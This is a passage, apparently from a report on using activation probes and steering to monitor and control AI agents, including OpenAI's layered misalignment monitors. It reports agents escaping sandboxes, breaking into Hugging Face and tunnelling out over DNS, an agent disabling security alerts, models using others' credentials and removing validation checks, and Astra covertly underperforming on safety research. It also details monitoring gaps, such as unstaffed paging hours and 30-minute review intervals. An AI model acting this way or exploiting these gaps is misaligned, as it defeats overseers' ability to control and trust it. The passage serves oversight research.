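| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
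| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting clearly did best, and its lead grew with model size. It scored about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference of means stayed below 0.35 on both. With every steering method, each increase in strength made the answers follow the instruction less well.

The probe's direction detects concepts as well as the difference of means does, but it is less than half as effective for steering. An overseer therefore can't assume that a probe that detects a concept well also gives a good direction for editing the model's activations.

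Newer work has revised part of this ranking. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the sparse autoencoders did badly because their features were poorly labeled. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and kept the 50 best matches among features that also seemed able to influence the output. With these features, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA's score in AxBench but still fell short of prompting. The method also starts with features that work and finds concepts to match them, whereas an overseer starts with a concept, such as tampering with tests, and may find no feature for it.

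AxBench mostly measures whether a method can add a topic to a short answer. Overseers more often want to stop an agent from doing something, and an instruction can fail to do that. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studies small agents that ask needless questions. For example, a user asks for the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means even though the workspace contains only one such draft.

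One study treats each moment when a human has to step in as a label for the model's activations at that moment. Its experiments used a fixed rule in place of the human, and two annotators who checked samples of the rule's verdicts agreed with nearly all of them. The researchers trained one probe to predict whether the agent would ask and another to tell whether the request was ambiguous. In four of the five model families they studied, the second probe showed that the model represented the request as clear even when the agent asked. Changing the activations to push that reading further towards "clear" had almost no effect in the two families where they tried it.

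Edits along the direction of the asking probe turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into actions, depending on the family, when the team set the probe's reading beyond its average for steps in which the agent acted. Setting the reading to that average changed only 12% to 20% in four of the families, so the effective edit moved the model past its normal range. Random directions changed at most one case in 74, but the team tested them only with the milder edit.

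For live use, a gate combines both probes. The software edits a single token, and only when one probe classifies the request as clear while the other predicts a question. The test used Qwen2.5-3B and three sets of 200 requests. A simulated overseer watched some of the requests and stepped in when the agent failed.

| Condition | Interventions in the three sets |
|---|---|
| No change | 67, 65, 72 |
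| "Do not ask unnecessary questions" in the system prompt | 80, 66, 82 |
| Gated steering | 9, 0, 2 |

With steering, failures fell by 74% to 83%, counting the requests the overseer didn't watch. In each set, the agent also stopped asking two to four of about 93 useful questions and acted on the ambiguous requests instead, which is usually the worse mistake.

This is a counterexample to AxBench, but a narrow one. The model is small and weak, the team tried only one wording of the instruction, and a stronger model might have followed it. The finding about gates may apply more widely. On gemma-2-2b, with the same gate, the probe's direction reduced the overseer's burden by 63%, while a direction that captured only the style of asking, taken from prompts telling the model always or never to ask, reduced it by 89%. Zavattari and colleagues conclude that the selectivity comes from the gate and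 that the best direction to push along varies from model to model.

They also found a failure that they could fix without editing activations. Their agents often asked a question, received the answer and asked again. The harness had left the agent's question out of the next prompt, and putting it back ended the problem in the two models they retested. Checking what text the agent receives takes less work than any edit to its activations, so it should come first.

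### Keeping a model within its normal range

A cap suits properties that are harmless in moderation. Lu and colleagues applied one to the character of three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with several prompts per role. For each model, they averaged the activations for the roles it fully adopted and subtracted the result from the average for its ordinary answers. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A high reading along it means the model is close to its usual character.

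Models drifted away from that character in some conversations without anyone trying to make them. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, their readings stayed near the usual level when they helped with code or writing, but fell in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted the next reading well but predicted the change from the previous reading poorly. This suggests that the model responds mainly to what the user has just written, and that an ordinary request can bring it back to that character.

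The cap here is a minimum, $\tau$, and the edit raises any lower reading to $\tau$. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of readings in their collection of answers, which included answers in and out of character. They had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects (8 of the 64 in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama).

They tested the cap on prompts that tell the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Without the cap, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers compared many combinations of layers and thresholds on these same tests and reported the best, so the result may somewhat overstate the cap's effect. They also replayed a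 conversation in which Llama had eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. With the cap, the model's response identified the danger and suggested that the user seek out other people.

Such a cap would probably have little effect on the coding agent. Coding conversations stayed in the normal range anyway, and an agent could delete a failing test while staying in the model's usual character. The axis measures distance from that character, which is only loosely related to harm. For example, when the model played an angel or a demon, its readings were about equally far from normal, but only the demon gave many harmful answers.

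The threshold also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages, using prompts translated by a language model and not checked by a human. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, while two independent runs in English gave 0.969. In all 30 other languages, the average reading for ordinary answers was below the English threshold. Lu and colleagues had set that threshold close to the English average, so even a small shift was enough to fall below it. A cap that used the English threshold would therefore keep editing a model that was behaving normally in Swahili.

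The English direction carried over to other languages better than the English threshold. In nine languages, Yoo and colleagues used a well-known prompt that makes the model play a harmful character. Steering towards the assistant end reduced clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23%, and using each language's own axis instead of the English one changed the result by only about two percentage points. They measured where ordinary answers lie relative to the cap but did not test how the cap changes those answers, so the practical harm of an English threshold is unknown.

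### Suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested

Activation edits can also help evaluators find out why a model behaves well. In a honeypot test, a model gets a chance to do something wrong, apparently unnoticed, such as deleting incriminating files before a compliance scan. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model did nothing wrong in any of 100 such scenarios. But in over 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so the results may not show what it would do if it didn't think so.

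The researchers suppressed directions related to this suspicion. Some were sparse autoencoder features, including one labelled "Fake or suspicious content". Others came from contrasting statements, for instance that the assistant is talking with a user versus undergoing a simulated test. Suppressing any of these directions made the model mention tests less often. With some of them, the model also began to misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. As a control, the team perturbed the model equally strongly along ten random features, and it never misbehaved. Disturbance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results with the chosen directions.

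The effect depended heavily on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases, and in a test involving financial crimes it stayed at zero. Even with the most damaging edit, Sonnet 4.5 behaved slightly better than the unedited Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 honeypot scenarios. Anthropic reasonably concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests.

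The edits' effect on the model is less clear. In one scenario the edited model deleted the incriminating files without writing anything about whether it should. The edit may have removed its suspicion or damaged its reasoning. Anthropic also acknowledges that its vectors could combine suspicion with ethical behaviour, as the vector in the two-dimensional example combined tampering with haste. The team considers this unlikely because the contrasting statements contain nothing about good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out.

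Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found "only modest behavioral effects" from this awareness. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment also showed that an edit that seems unrelated to ethics can make a model behave worse, so overseers have to test edits for harmful behaviour as well as for lost ability.

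### Edits that stay in the weights

A weight edit persists, so the edited model runs without probes or extra code. This makes weight edits attractive for fixing recurring faults.

Early methods rewrote single facts. For example, a model edited to name a new city as a company's headquarters may still give the old country when asked where the company is based. Zavattari and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that repeatedly found that such edits fail to carry over to related facts. Behaviour is even harder to edit, because the right action depends on the situation. For example, an edit that stops an agent from asking needless questions should still let it ask useful ones.

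Zavattari and colleagues tested whether knowing where a decision happens in a model helps in training it. They trained LoRA edits on their rule-based overseer's corrections and on the model's own replies that needed no correction. One version could change only the layers where their activation edits had worked, and the other could change all layers. To pass, an edit had to reduce the overseer's interventions and burden by at least half, lose no more than 10 of about 100 useful questions, and leave general ability nearly intact. They ran each version once on Gemma and three times on each of the other models.

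| Model | Edit to selected layers | Edit to all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed all 3 runs | Failed all 3; lost 11 to 14 useful questions |
| gemma-2-2b | Failed; never asked any question | Passed |
| OLMo-3-7B | Failed all 3; lost 12 to 15 useful questions | Passed all 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Failed all 3; lost 51 to 92 useful questions | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed all 3 |

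Training all layers was the safer choice in every model family but one. The narrow edit on gemma-2-2b overcorrected, so the model learned never to ask and acted on all 100 ambiguous requests. As the edit was extended to more layers, the model first learned this crude rule, and it learned the conditional rule for when to ask only when the edit covered 18 of the 26 layers.

The researchers twice wrote down a rule for predicting which version would work, and each rule failed on models they hadn't used to devise it. So for now an overseer has to train and test each edit to find out whether it works. The tests also have to check for new faults. On Qwen2.5-3B, training all layers removed most of the needless questions, but in 9 to 15 of 100 cases it made the model repeat questions that the user had already answered. The harness had caused the same fault earlier, but here the cause was in the weights.

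### A dashboard that users can read and edit

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a small prototype that combines reading and editing. Next to a chat window, it shows the model's current guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. Users who disagree with a guess can lock it at a different value, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

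The chatbot is LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. To read the model's guess about the user's gender, the software adds "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's message and applies a linear probe to the activations at the last token of that phrase. The researchers trained the probes on thousands of conversations in which language models played different kinds of users. For editing, they trained separate probes on the last token of the user's message, where the model prepares its answer. The software adds these probes' directions to the activations at ten layers while the model writes.

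Like AxBench, this work found that the best directions for reading and for editing differ. The editing probes were slightly less accurate than the reading probes at identifying the user's attributes (91% to 96%, compared with 94% to 98%), but they were better at changing the model's answers. Chen and colleagues pushed the model towards opposite values, such as high and low education, and asked GPT-4 to tell the two answers apart. GPT-4 did so on 93% to 100% of questions with the editing probes and 80% to 93% with the reading probes.

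Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, tried the system. They asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six messages, the system's guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the accuracy on invented conversations. Over whole conversations, accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women. A guess that was wrong about the user could still be accurate about the model. For example, one man saw that the model had classified him as a woman, and it was suggesting dresses.

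The edits also had unplanned effects. The chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights. A participant who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day one when he lowered the same setting. Some participants received more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. In these cases the edit exposed a bias in the model, and users found it by trying settings that no researcher had listed.

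Participants rated their wish to use the controls at 6 out of 7 on average, and several preferred them to writing long prompts about themselves. Seven participants worried about privacy. The system is modest evidence that such readings would work for oversight, because its users could check the readings against answers they already knew. Someone overseeing a coding agent has no known answer against which to check a reading of whether the agent intends to cheat.

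### Long tasks and deployed products

Most of these experiments are much shorter than an agent's task would be. The answers in AxBench have at most 128 tokens, the agents in the human-interventions study reply in one line, and the longest conversations in the Assistant Axis study run to 15 turns. The closest to agent work are 50 automated audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which another model led it through multi-turn scenarios, some with tools. To keep the model coherent, Anthropic had to use weaker edits in these audits than in the single-prompt tests. Anthropic set the strengths by trial and error and left garbled transcripts out of the analysis, so the results don't show how often steering makes a model incoherent in normal use.

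An edit can do more damage over a longer task. Its effects remain in the text and the cache, so if the overseer turns the edit off after 200 steps, the agent continues from a history that the edit has shaped. To undo the edit fully, the overseer would have to return to the point where it began, restore any files the agent has changed since then, and run everything again.

A gate's mistakes also do more harm than a monitor's false alarms, because a wrong edit changes what the agent does next, while a false alarm might only send a step to a slower check. As with false alarms, wrong edits have more chances to occur in longer tasks. Lu and colleagues checked for side effects with four general tests, and Zavattari and colleagues checked gated steering with a set of 12 questions, but neither study measured whether an agent still writes good code after hours of editing. The agent may also react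 to the edit itself, since models can sometimes describe what someone has added to their activations.

None of these studies describes a commercial product that edits activations while customers use it. Chen and colleagues built a prototype, and Anthropic edited Sonnet 4.5's activations as part of assessing the model. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, still listed using such interventions in production as an open challenge. The studies don't show whether an interpretability company such as Goodfire now sells activation editing as a service, or whether a large provider uses it without saying so. Google's and Anthropic's probes for misuse are much closer to routine use. When they detect an attack, the systems around them flag or stop the exchange without changing the model's activations.

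## The safety argument for monitoring and intervening in running agents

Google and Anthropic built their probes to catch users who want help with cyberattacks or weapons. As *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out, neither system tackles misconduct by the model itself. OpenAI has since put activation probes to that use, as the first stage of a system that monitors its own agents. The argument that such a system makes agents safer rests on five premises:

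1. Before an agent does something harmful, its activations contain a sign of it.
2. Software can read that sign quickly and cheaply enough for routine use.
3. The sign reveals something that the agent's text and actions do not.
4. The overseer has an intervention that prevents the harm without causing a worse one.
5. A person or an automatic rule acts on the alarm in time.

The monitor prevents a harm only if four of these premises hold: the activations contain a sign of the harm, the software reads it in time, an effective intervention exists, and someone uses it. If each held in 80% of the cases where the ones before it held, the monitor would prevent $0.8^4$, or 41%, of harms. The remaining premise, that the sign gives information the text doesn't, determines how much of this prevention is due to internal access. If a monitor that reads only text would have stopped most of the same harms,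 the probes add little, however accurate they are.

### OpenAI's monitoring system

In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed sessions only after they had ended (Tarre, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, 2026). Such a review can't stop anything during the session. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. On 29 October it described the new four-layer system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

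| Layer | What it examines | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The agent's activations | Flagged activity goes to the reviewer, along with a random 5% of the rest |
| 1: model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Suspicious cases go to an investigative agent |
| 2: investigative agent | The agent's full history, and evidence it gathers by running code in isolation | The case goes to layer 3 or, where a workload has no layer 3, straight to a person if it is serious |
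| 3: automated investigation | The transcript alongside network logs, other system records and past incidents | The investigator decides whether to alert a person |

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains that OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. This suits the first stage of a cascade, because later stages can dismiss a false alarm but cannot catch a case that was never passed to them. The random sample gives each missed case a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer anyway. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company takes this sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

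OpenAI sends internal Codex traffic and frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which its most advanced models learn by trial and reward, straight to the reviewer without using the probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that the probes catch too little to filter such sensitive work or that they raise too many false alarms. The first reading fits better, because skipping the probes sends the reviewer everything, which is more than the probes would send even with many false alarms. Either way, activations don't affect what the reviewer reads for these two kinds of work.

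The system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September. It also covers most work with models that OpenAI rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking. Outside reviewers tested an earlier version and found gaps in its coverage. OpenAI says it has closed most of them.

### The Hugging Face replay and the September escape

The July attack began in an internal test of hacking ability. The agents found an unknown vulnerability in a server that stores software packages and used it to reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. They gained further privileges inside OpenAI's research environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, where they read solutions to the test in a database. They coordinated through an improvised message board,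 according to Diario TI, and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running in these tests.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its new monitors switched on. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity".

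That is plausible, since 30 hours is a long time. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. The company also strengthened the monitors after learning how the attack unfolded, so the replay resembles a test on examples its builders had already seen. And it tested only the alert, not whether anyone would notice it, understand it and decide to stop an experiment that colleagues cared about.

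The September event also tested how people responded. During a live training run, a model used DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that responders could investigate while the run was still underway. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October.

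Neither event shows what the probes alone contributed. They may have contributed nothing in September, because the system that OpenAI described a month later does not use probes on frontier reinforcement learning runs. Both escapes also involved commands and network traffic that a monitor could have caught without reading the model's internal state.

### A sign before the harm

An internal sign is useful only if it appears well before a harmful command or distinguishes that command from an innocent one that looks the same. The model computes each tool call from its activations, so there is always some sign just before the coding agent deletes a test. But a sign that appears only then is no more useful than the command itself, which the harness can inspect before running it.

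Some experiments have found such signs. Sinha's retrained probe predicted, up to two steps ahead, whether an agent would obey an injected instruction, and the Jacobian lens showed "fake" before Opus 4.6 had written anything about planting a bug. Serious harms also tend to take many steps. In July, more than a day passed between the first escape and the breach of Hugging Face, so a monitor that missed the start of the attack would have had many more chances to detect it.

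The premise is weaker when the model doesn't represent its own conduct as wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that a user had told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications as well and disabled security alerts. If that account is right, a deception probe would have had nothing to detect, and a probe that actually tracks obedience might have scored the step as fully obedient. The premise is also weaker when the agent lacks relevant information. Deleting the only copy of a file is much worse than deleting a spare one, but the activations can't reflect the difference if nothing the agent has read reveals which copy it is.

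Other harms may not come from any single decision. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI report on sessions in which Astra added needless prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or work on capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the description was safety research and about 16% when it was capabilities.

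A gap like this appears only in averages over many tasks, since any one poor attempt could be an honest failure. The reasoning text contained some advance signs, but they were usually no more explicit than a brief ethical doubt, which a model might also express before doing excellent work. The motive is also unclear. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats the tasks as dubious but doesn't openly refuse them.

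Misconduct is most likely to produce an early internal sign when it takes planning and many steps, as the most damaging cases probably do. The agent's activations may contain no usable sign of a misunderstanding or of slightly worse work.

### The cost of reading and keeping the signals

A probe is easily fast enough to run alongside the model. OpenAI's activation classifiers inspect every token the model produces, SecurityWeek reported in August, and a linear probe on gpt-oss-120b would add about 0.002% to the computation. Storing the activations is more demanding. The table assumes a job of 100,000 tokens, two bytes for each number and about four bytes of text per token.

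| What the overseer keeps | Storage per job |
|---|---|
| The text | 0.4 MB |
| One probe score per token | 0.2 MB |
| Activations from one layer of gpt-oss-120b | 0.6 GB |
| Activations from all its layers | 21 GB |
| Activations from all layers of DeepSeek's V4-Pro | 350 GB |

A company that served a million such jobs a day on gpt-oss-120b would have to store about 21 million gigabytes daily if it kept everything, so it would almost certainly keep the scores and discard the activations. Investigators who wanted to try a new probe after an incident would then have to run the old text through the same model again, which takes roughly as much computation as the original job. They could do this only if they had the text, and OpenAI has promised some customers that it will retain none of their data. Diario TI notes that this can also limit the context available to the monitors.

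Most of the computing cost comes after the probe. Suppose OpenAI's probes flagged 5.5% of activity, the share that Anthropic's probe passes on. The random sample would add 5% of the remaining 94.5%, so the reviewer would read

$$0.055+0.05\times0.945\approx0.102$$

or about 10% of the traffic, and nearly half of its work would come from the random sample. For the workloads that skip the probes, the reviewer has to read everything, about ten times as much.

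OpenAI can't simply switch to a cheaper monitoring model. In its tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, though OpenAI acknowledges this was partly because it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes OpenAI's new controls together as "a substantial safety overhead".

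The later stages also determine how quickly the system reacts. For frontier training and internal Codex traffic, the reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes. At 100 tokens per second, an agent can write 180,000 tokens in half an hour, and may have run every command in them before the reviewer checks.

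When a single command can do the harm, the monitor has to check it before it runs. If a reviewer needed five seconds per command, a job with 300 commands would take 25 minutes longer. A probe's score is ready as soon as the model has written the command, so the harness could use the scores to screen every command and hold only the doubtful ones for the reviewer. The probe's speed is most useful here, but the screening only works if the probe misses few dangerous commands.

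### What internal signals add to the text

Much of the interest in probes comes from worry about the alternatives. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a system monitorable to the extent that the available evidence reveals how it is behaving and whether it is working properly. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the chain of thought can be used for monitoring. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

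*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage in which OpenAI says that, if future models get worse in the same way, the company expects to become much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI is therefore investigating alternatives, including methods based on activations.

Probes may not be able to meet the need for an alternative. In most of the sessions where Astra underperformed on safety research, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors didn't flag the behaviour. In principle, an internal signal should help most in such cases, but Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did little better than guessing on a model trained to underperform at maths.

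For escapes and break-ins, the best evidence may lie outside the model altogether. A DNS query from an isolated machine appears in a network log whatever the agent was computing at the time. OpenAI's layer 3 uses exactly such records, and the work that skips the probes is the work where the company wants the fullest review. If probes saw much that the reviewer couldn't, we would expect OpenAI to run them there as well, as an additional check. (It may have reasons of its own for keeping probes out of training, so this isn't conclusive.)

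The best way to settle the question would be to repeat the Hugging Face replay and other recorded incidents with the probes switched off, then check whether the system catches fewer of them or catches them later. OpenAI's October account gives no numerical detection rates, either overall or by layer.

The remaining case for probes is more modest. Their errors differ enough from those of text classifiers to make the combination useful, at least for misuse. They also take so little compute that they can run on more traffic than anyone could review in full. An overseer who can review only a tenth of an agent's work benefits a good deal if probes pick out the tenth that most needs review, even if a careful reader would have found the same problems in the text.

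### Pausing, restricting, rolling back and editing

Suppose a probe flags the coding agent shortly before it deletes `test_parse_date`. The overseer can respond in several ways, each requiring different information.

| Intervention | What the overseer has to know | Cost if the alarm was false | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | That something may be wrong | Delay | Earlier harm, and other agents that keep running |
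| Restrict its permissions | Which access the harm requires | The agent may be unable to finish | Other routes to the same result |
| Roll back to an earlier point | When the trouble began | The work since then | Effects outside the sandbox; the agent may do the same again |
| Edit its activations | What is wrong, and which change corrects it | Unknown changes in later behaviour | Whether the edit worked |

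An intervention is worth making on an alarm if

$$q\,s\,H>(1-q)\,D$$

where $q$ is the share of alarms that are real, $s$ is the share of real cases in which the intervention prevents the harm, $H$ is the size of the harm, and $D$ is the damage that the intervention does to a harmless run. Say that 2% of alarms are real and that each harm would take 1,000 hours to repair. A pause that always works and costs a harmless run one hour is clearly worthwhile, because 20 is greater than 0.98. If an edit prevents the harm in 60% of real cases, the left side falls to 12, and the edit is worth making only if it does less than about 12 hours of damage to each harmless run.

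The overseer can estimate the harm from an hour's pause much more easily than the harm from an edit, which depends on everything the agent does afterwards. For example, Anthropic's edits to Sonnet 4.5 suppressed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, and some also made it misbehave. The overseer can pause an agent without correctly diagnosing the problem, and if the alarm is false, the agent can continue from the same state.

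An edit can also destroy evidence. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction lowers the probe's score even if the agent still intends to delete the test, so the overseer sees a reassuring score that their own edit produced. Pausing the agent instead preserves its text, files and cached state for investigators to examine.

Pausing an agent also has drawbacks. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and one that is defending a network against an intruder shouldn't stop at all. In July, many agents worked together, so stopping one of them would have achieved little. A pause also ends the observation. OpenAI acknowledges that safeguards that block an action limit what researchers can learn about how the model would have acted without them.

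Restricting permissions is often a good second step because the agent can continue with harmless work. But the restriction has to hold whatever the model tries. OpenAI's audits have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that removed validation checks that blocked them. SecurityWeek reports that in August the company reorganised its networks so that one compromised workload can't reach the internet by itself.

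Rolling back works well for files in a sandbox, but it cannot undo an email the agent has sent. Restarting from the same text with the same weights may lead to the same action again, so a rollback usually needs some other change, such as a clearer instruction.

Editing activations makes the most sense when stopping the agent is dangerous or the fault is small and familiar, such as a habit of asking needless questions. If the overseer is worried about sabotage, pausing the agent is better. OpenAI says its system responds with alerts, investigations and pauses.

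An overseer who pauses an agent has to decide what to change before it resumes. OpenAI paused access to a long-running model when new failures appeared during internal use. Before restoring access, it built evaluations from the failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sessions and gave users more control. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that a company which keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb".

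Each round of fixes removes failures that the monitors caught, so the remaining failures are increasingly ones that the monitors miss. OpenAI leaves the rewards of flagged training samples unchanged so that models don't learn to hide, but failures that the monitors miss still survive each round. Williams similarly sees Astra's covert underperformance as an example of how misalignment could become harder to detect as developers reduce its visible forms.

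The objection is strongest against relying on monitoring alone. In August, OpenAI described three safeguards: monitoring, alignment, and security measures that limit what a model can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also lists monitoring beside alignment, sandboxing and blocking safeguards. A strong sandbox lengthens the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm, so a slow monitor is more likely to catch the problem in time.

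### From an alarm to an action

OpenAI's highest-priority alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes if paging, the service that notifies whoever is on duty, is switched on. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent the company from running paging around the clock for all work. It runs at all hours only for frontier training, during working hours for most other traffic, and not at all for internal Codex traffic.

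The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation. Under these rules, an alert from an evaluation at six on a Friday evening could wait until nine on Monday morning. That is 63 hours, about twice the warning time in the replay. For some critical alerts the system can pause the work automatically, which would close this gap if the alert were one of them. OpenAI is also building a rule that pauses the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. (eWeek described the rule in August as if it already applied, but at the end of October the company was still working on it.)

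A rough calculation shows why alerts need to be restricted. Suppose agents run a million sessions a day, ten of which involve serious misconduct. The full monitoring system catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.05% of the other sessions, the share of queries that Anthropic's misuse system flagged in its month of shadow deployment. People receive 509 alarms a day, of which nine are real. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes 127 hours, a full working day for 16 people. Anyone who has just dismissed 50 false alarms will probably pay less attention to the next alarm.

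Pausing automatically is much less of a burden. If each of the 509 sessions stopped for half an hour, the agents would lose about 255 hours in total, a tiny fraction of their running time. For ordinary coding jobs, it seems better to pause first and have a person look later. False alarms cost far more in a frontier training run because it ties up a large amount of expensive hardware, so it makes sense that OpenAI reserves round-the-clock human attention for that work.

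A safeguard that waits for a person cannot prevent a harm that takes seconds. The September response took at most 18 minutes from breach to review, which was fast by normal standards, but an agent that writes 100 tokens per second could produce 108,000 tokens in that time. Only an automatic hold on risky commands is quick enough to protect the coding agent's test file.

Alerts also have to go through a channel that the agent can't access. The agent that disabled security alerts because of an instruction about Slack apparently meant no harm, but a real attack afterwards could have gone unnoticed. An agent could disable monitoring software in the same way if the software runs on the agent's machine with the agent's permissions.

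When customers run the agents, OpenAI mostly leaves the response to them. A version of its system monitors tool use by models that cross its critical threshold for cyber capabilities, but flagged cases don't routinely go to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. If a business hasn't set up those alerts, the only person who can act may be the user who gave the agent its task, and that user may want it to continue.

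## How the same access can be misused, and who should hold it

A user who gets an alarm about their own agent may want it to carry on. If that user could also edit the agent's activations, they could remove whatever was making it hesitate. This kind of access works equally well for anyone, so its safety depends on who has it and what the rules let them do.

Reading an agent's internal state is mostly a risk to the people whose text the model processes and to the company that built the model, while editing that state is a risk to anyone who relies on the agent's work.

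### What reading can reveal

Activations look anonymous, but they can give away the text that produced them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in a standard transformer two different texts, $s$ and $s'$, lead to different activations at the last token:

$$s\neq s'\;\Longrightarrow\;r(s)\neq r(s')$$

Someone could build a model that breaks this rule, for example by giving two words identical starting values. But if the weights start out random and are then trained in the ordinary way, the probability that two different prompts produce the same activations is zero. The proof treats activations as exact numbers, but computers round them, so the researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no matches.

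The SIPIT algorithm recovers text from a model's activations one token at a time. It computes the activation that each candidate token would have produced after the text recovered so far, and keeps the token that matches. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

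These prompts are very short. Recovering a prompt from Llama took about 55 seconds per token, so a 10,000-token session would take more than six days on one GPU. The method also needs the activations at every position of a layer, and a copy of the model to test candidates on. The last activation alone would be enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to use it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also identifies efficient computation as the difficulty. The computation required is a weak protection, though, because it tends to fall, and because someone who already knows most of a prompt needs to recover only the rest.

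Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that they deserve the same legal protection as the text. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model's weights are not personal data, since training turns the original text into abstract representations. Nikolaou and colleagues reply that this reasoning doesn't cover the activations computed from a user's prompt. They seem to be right, so a provider that has promised to keep none of a customer's text can't keep the activations either.

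Probe scores reveal much less. A score stored in two bytes can take 65,536 values, fewer than the 201,088 tokens in gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary, so a single score can't identify its token. But ordinary text is predictable, so someone with the model and the probe could use a long series of scores to narrow down the text considerably. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that earlier studies often recovered a model's input from its output probabilities, even though those don't look like text either. Sharing one yes-or-no alarm per step is safer than sharing a score for every token.

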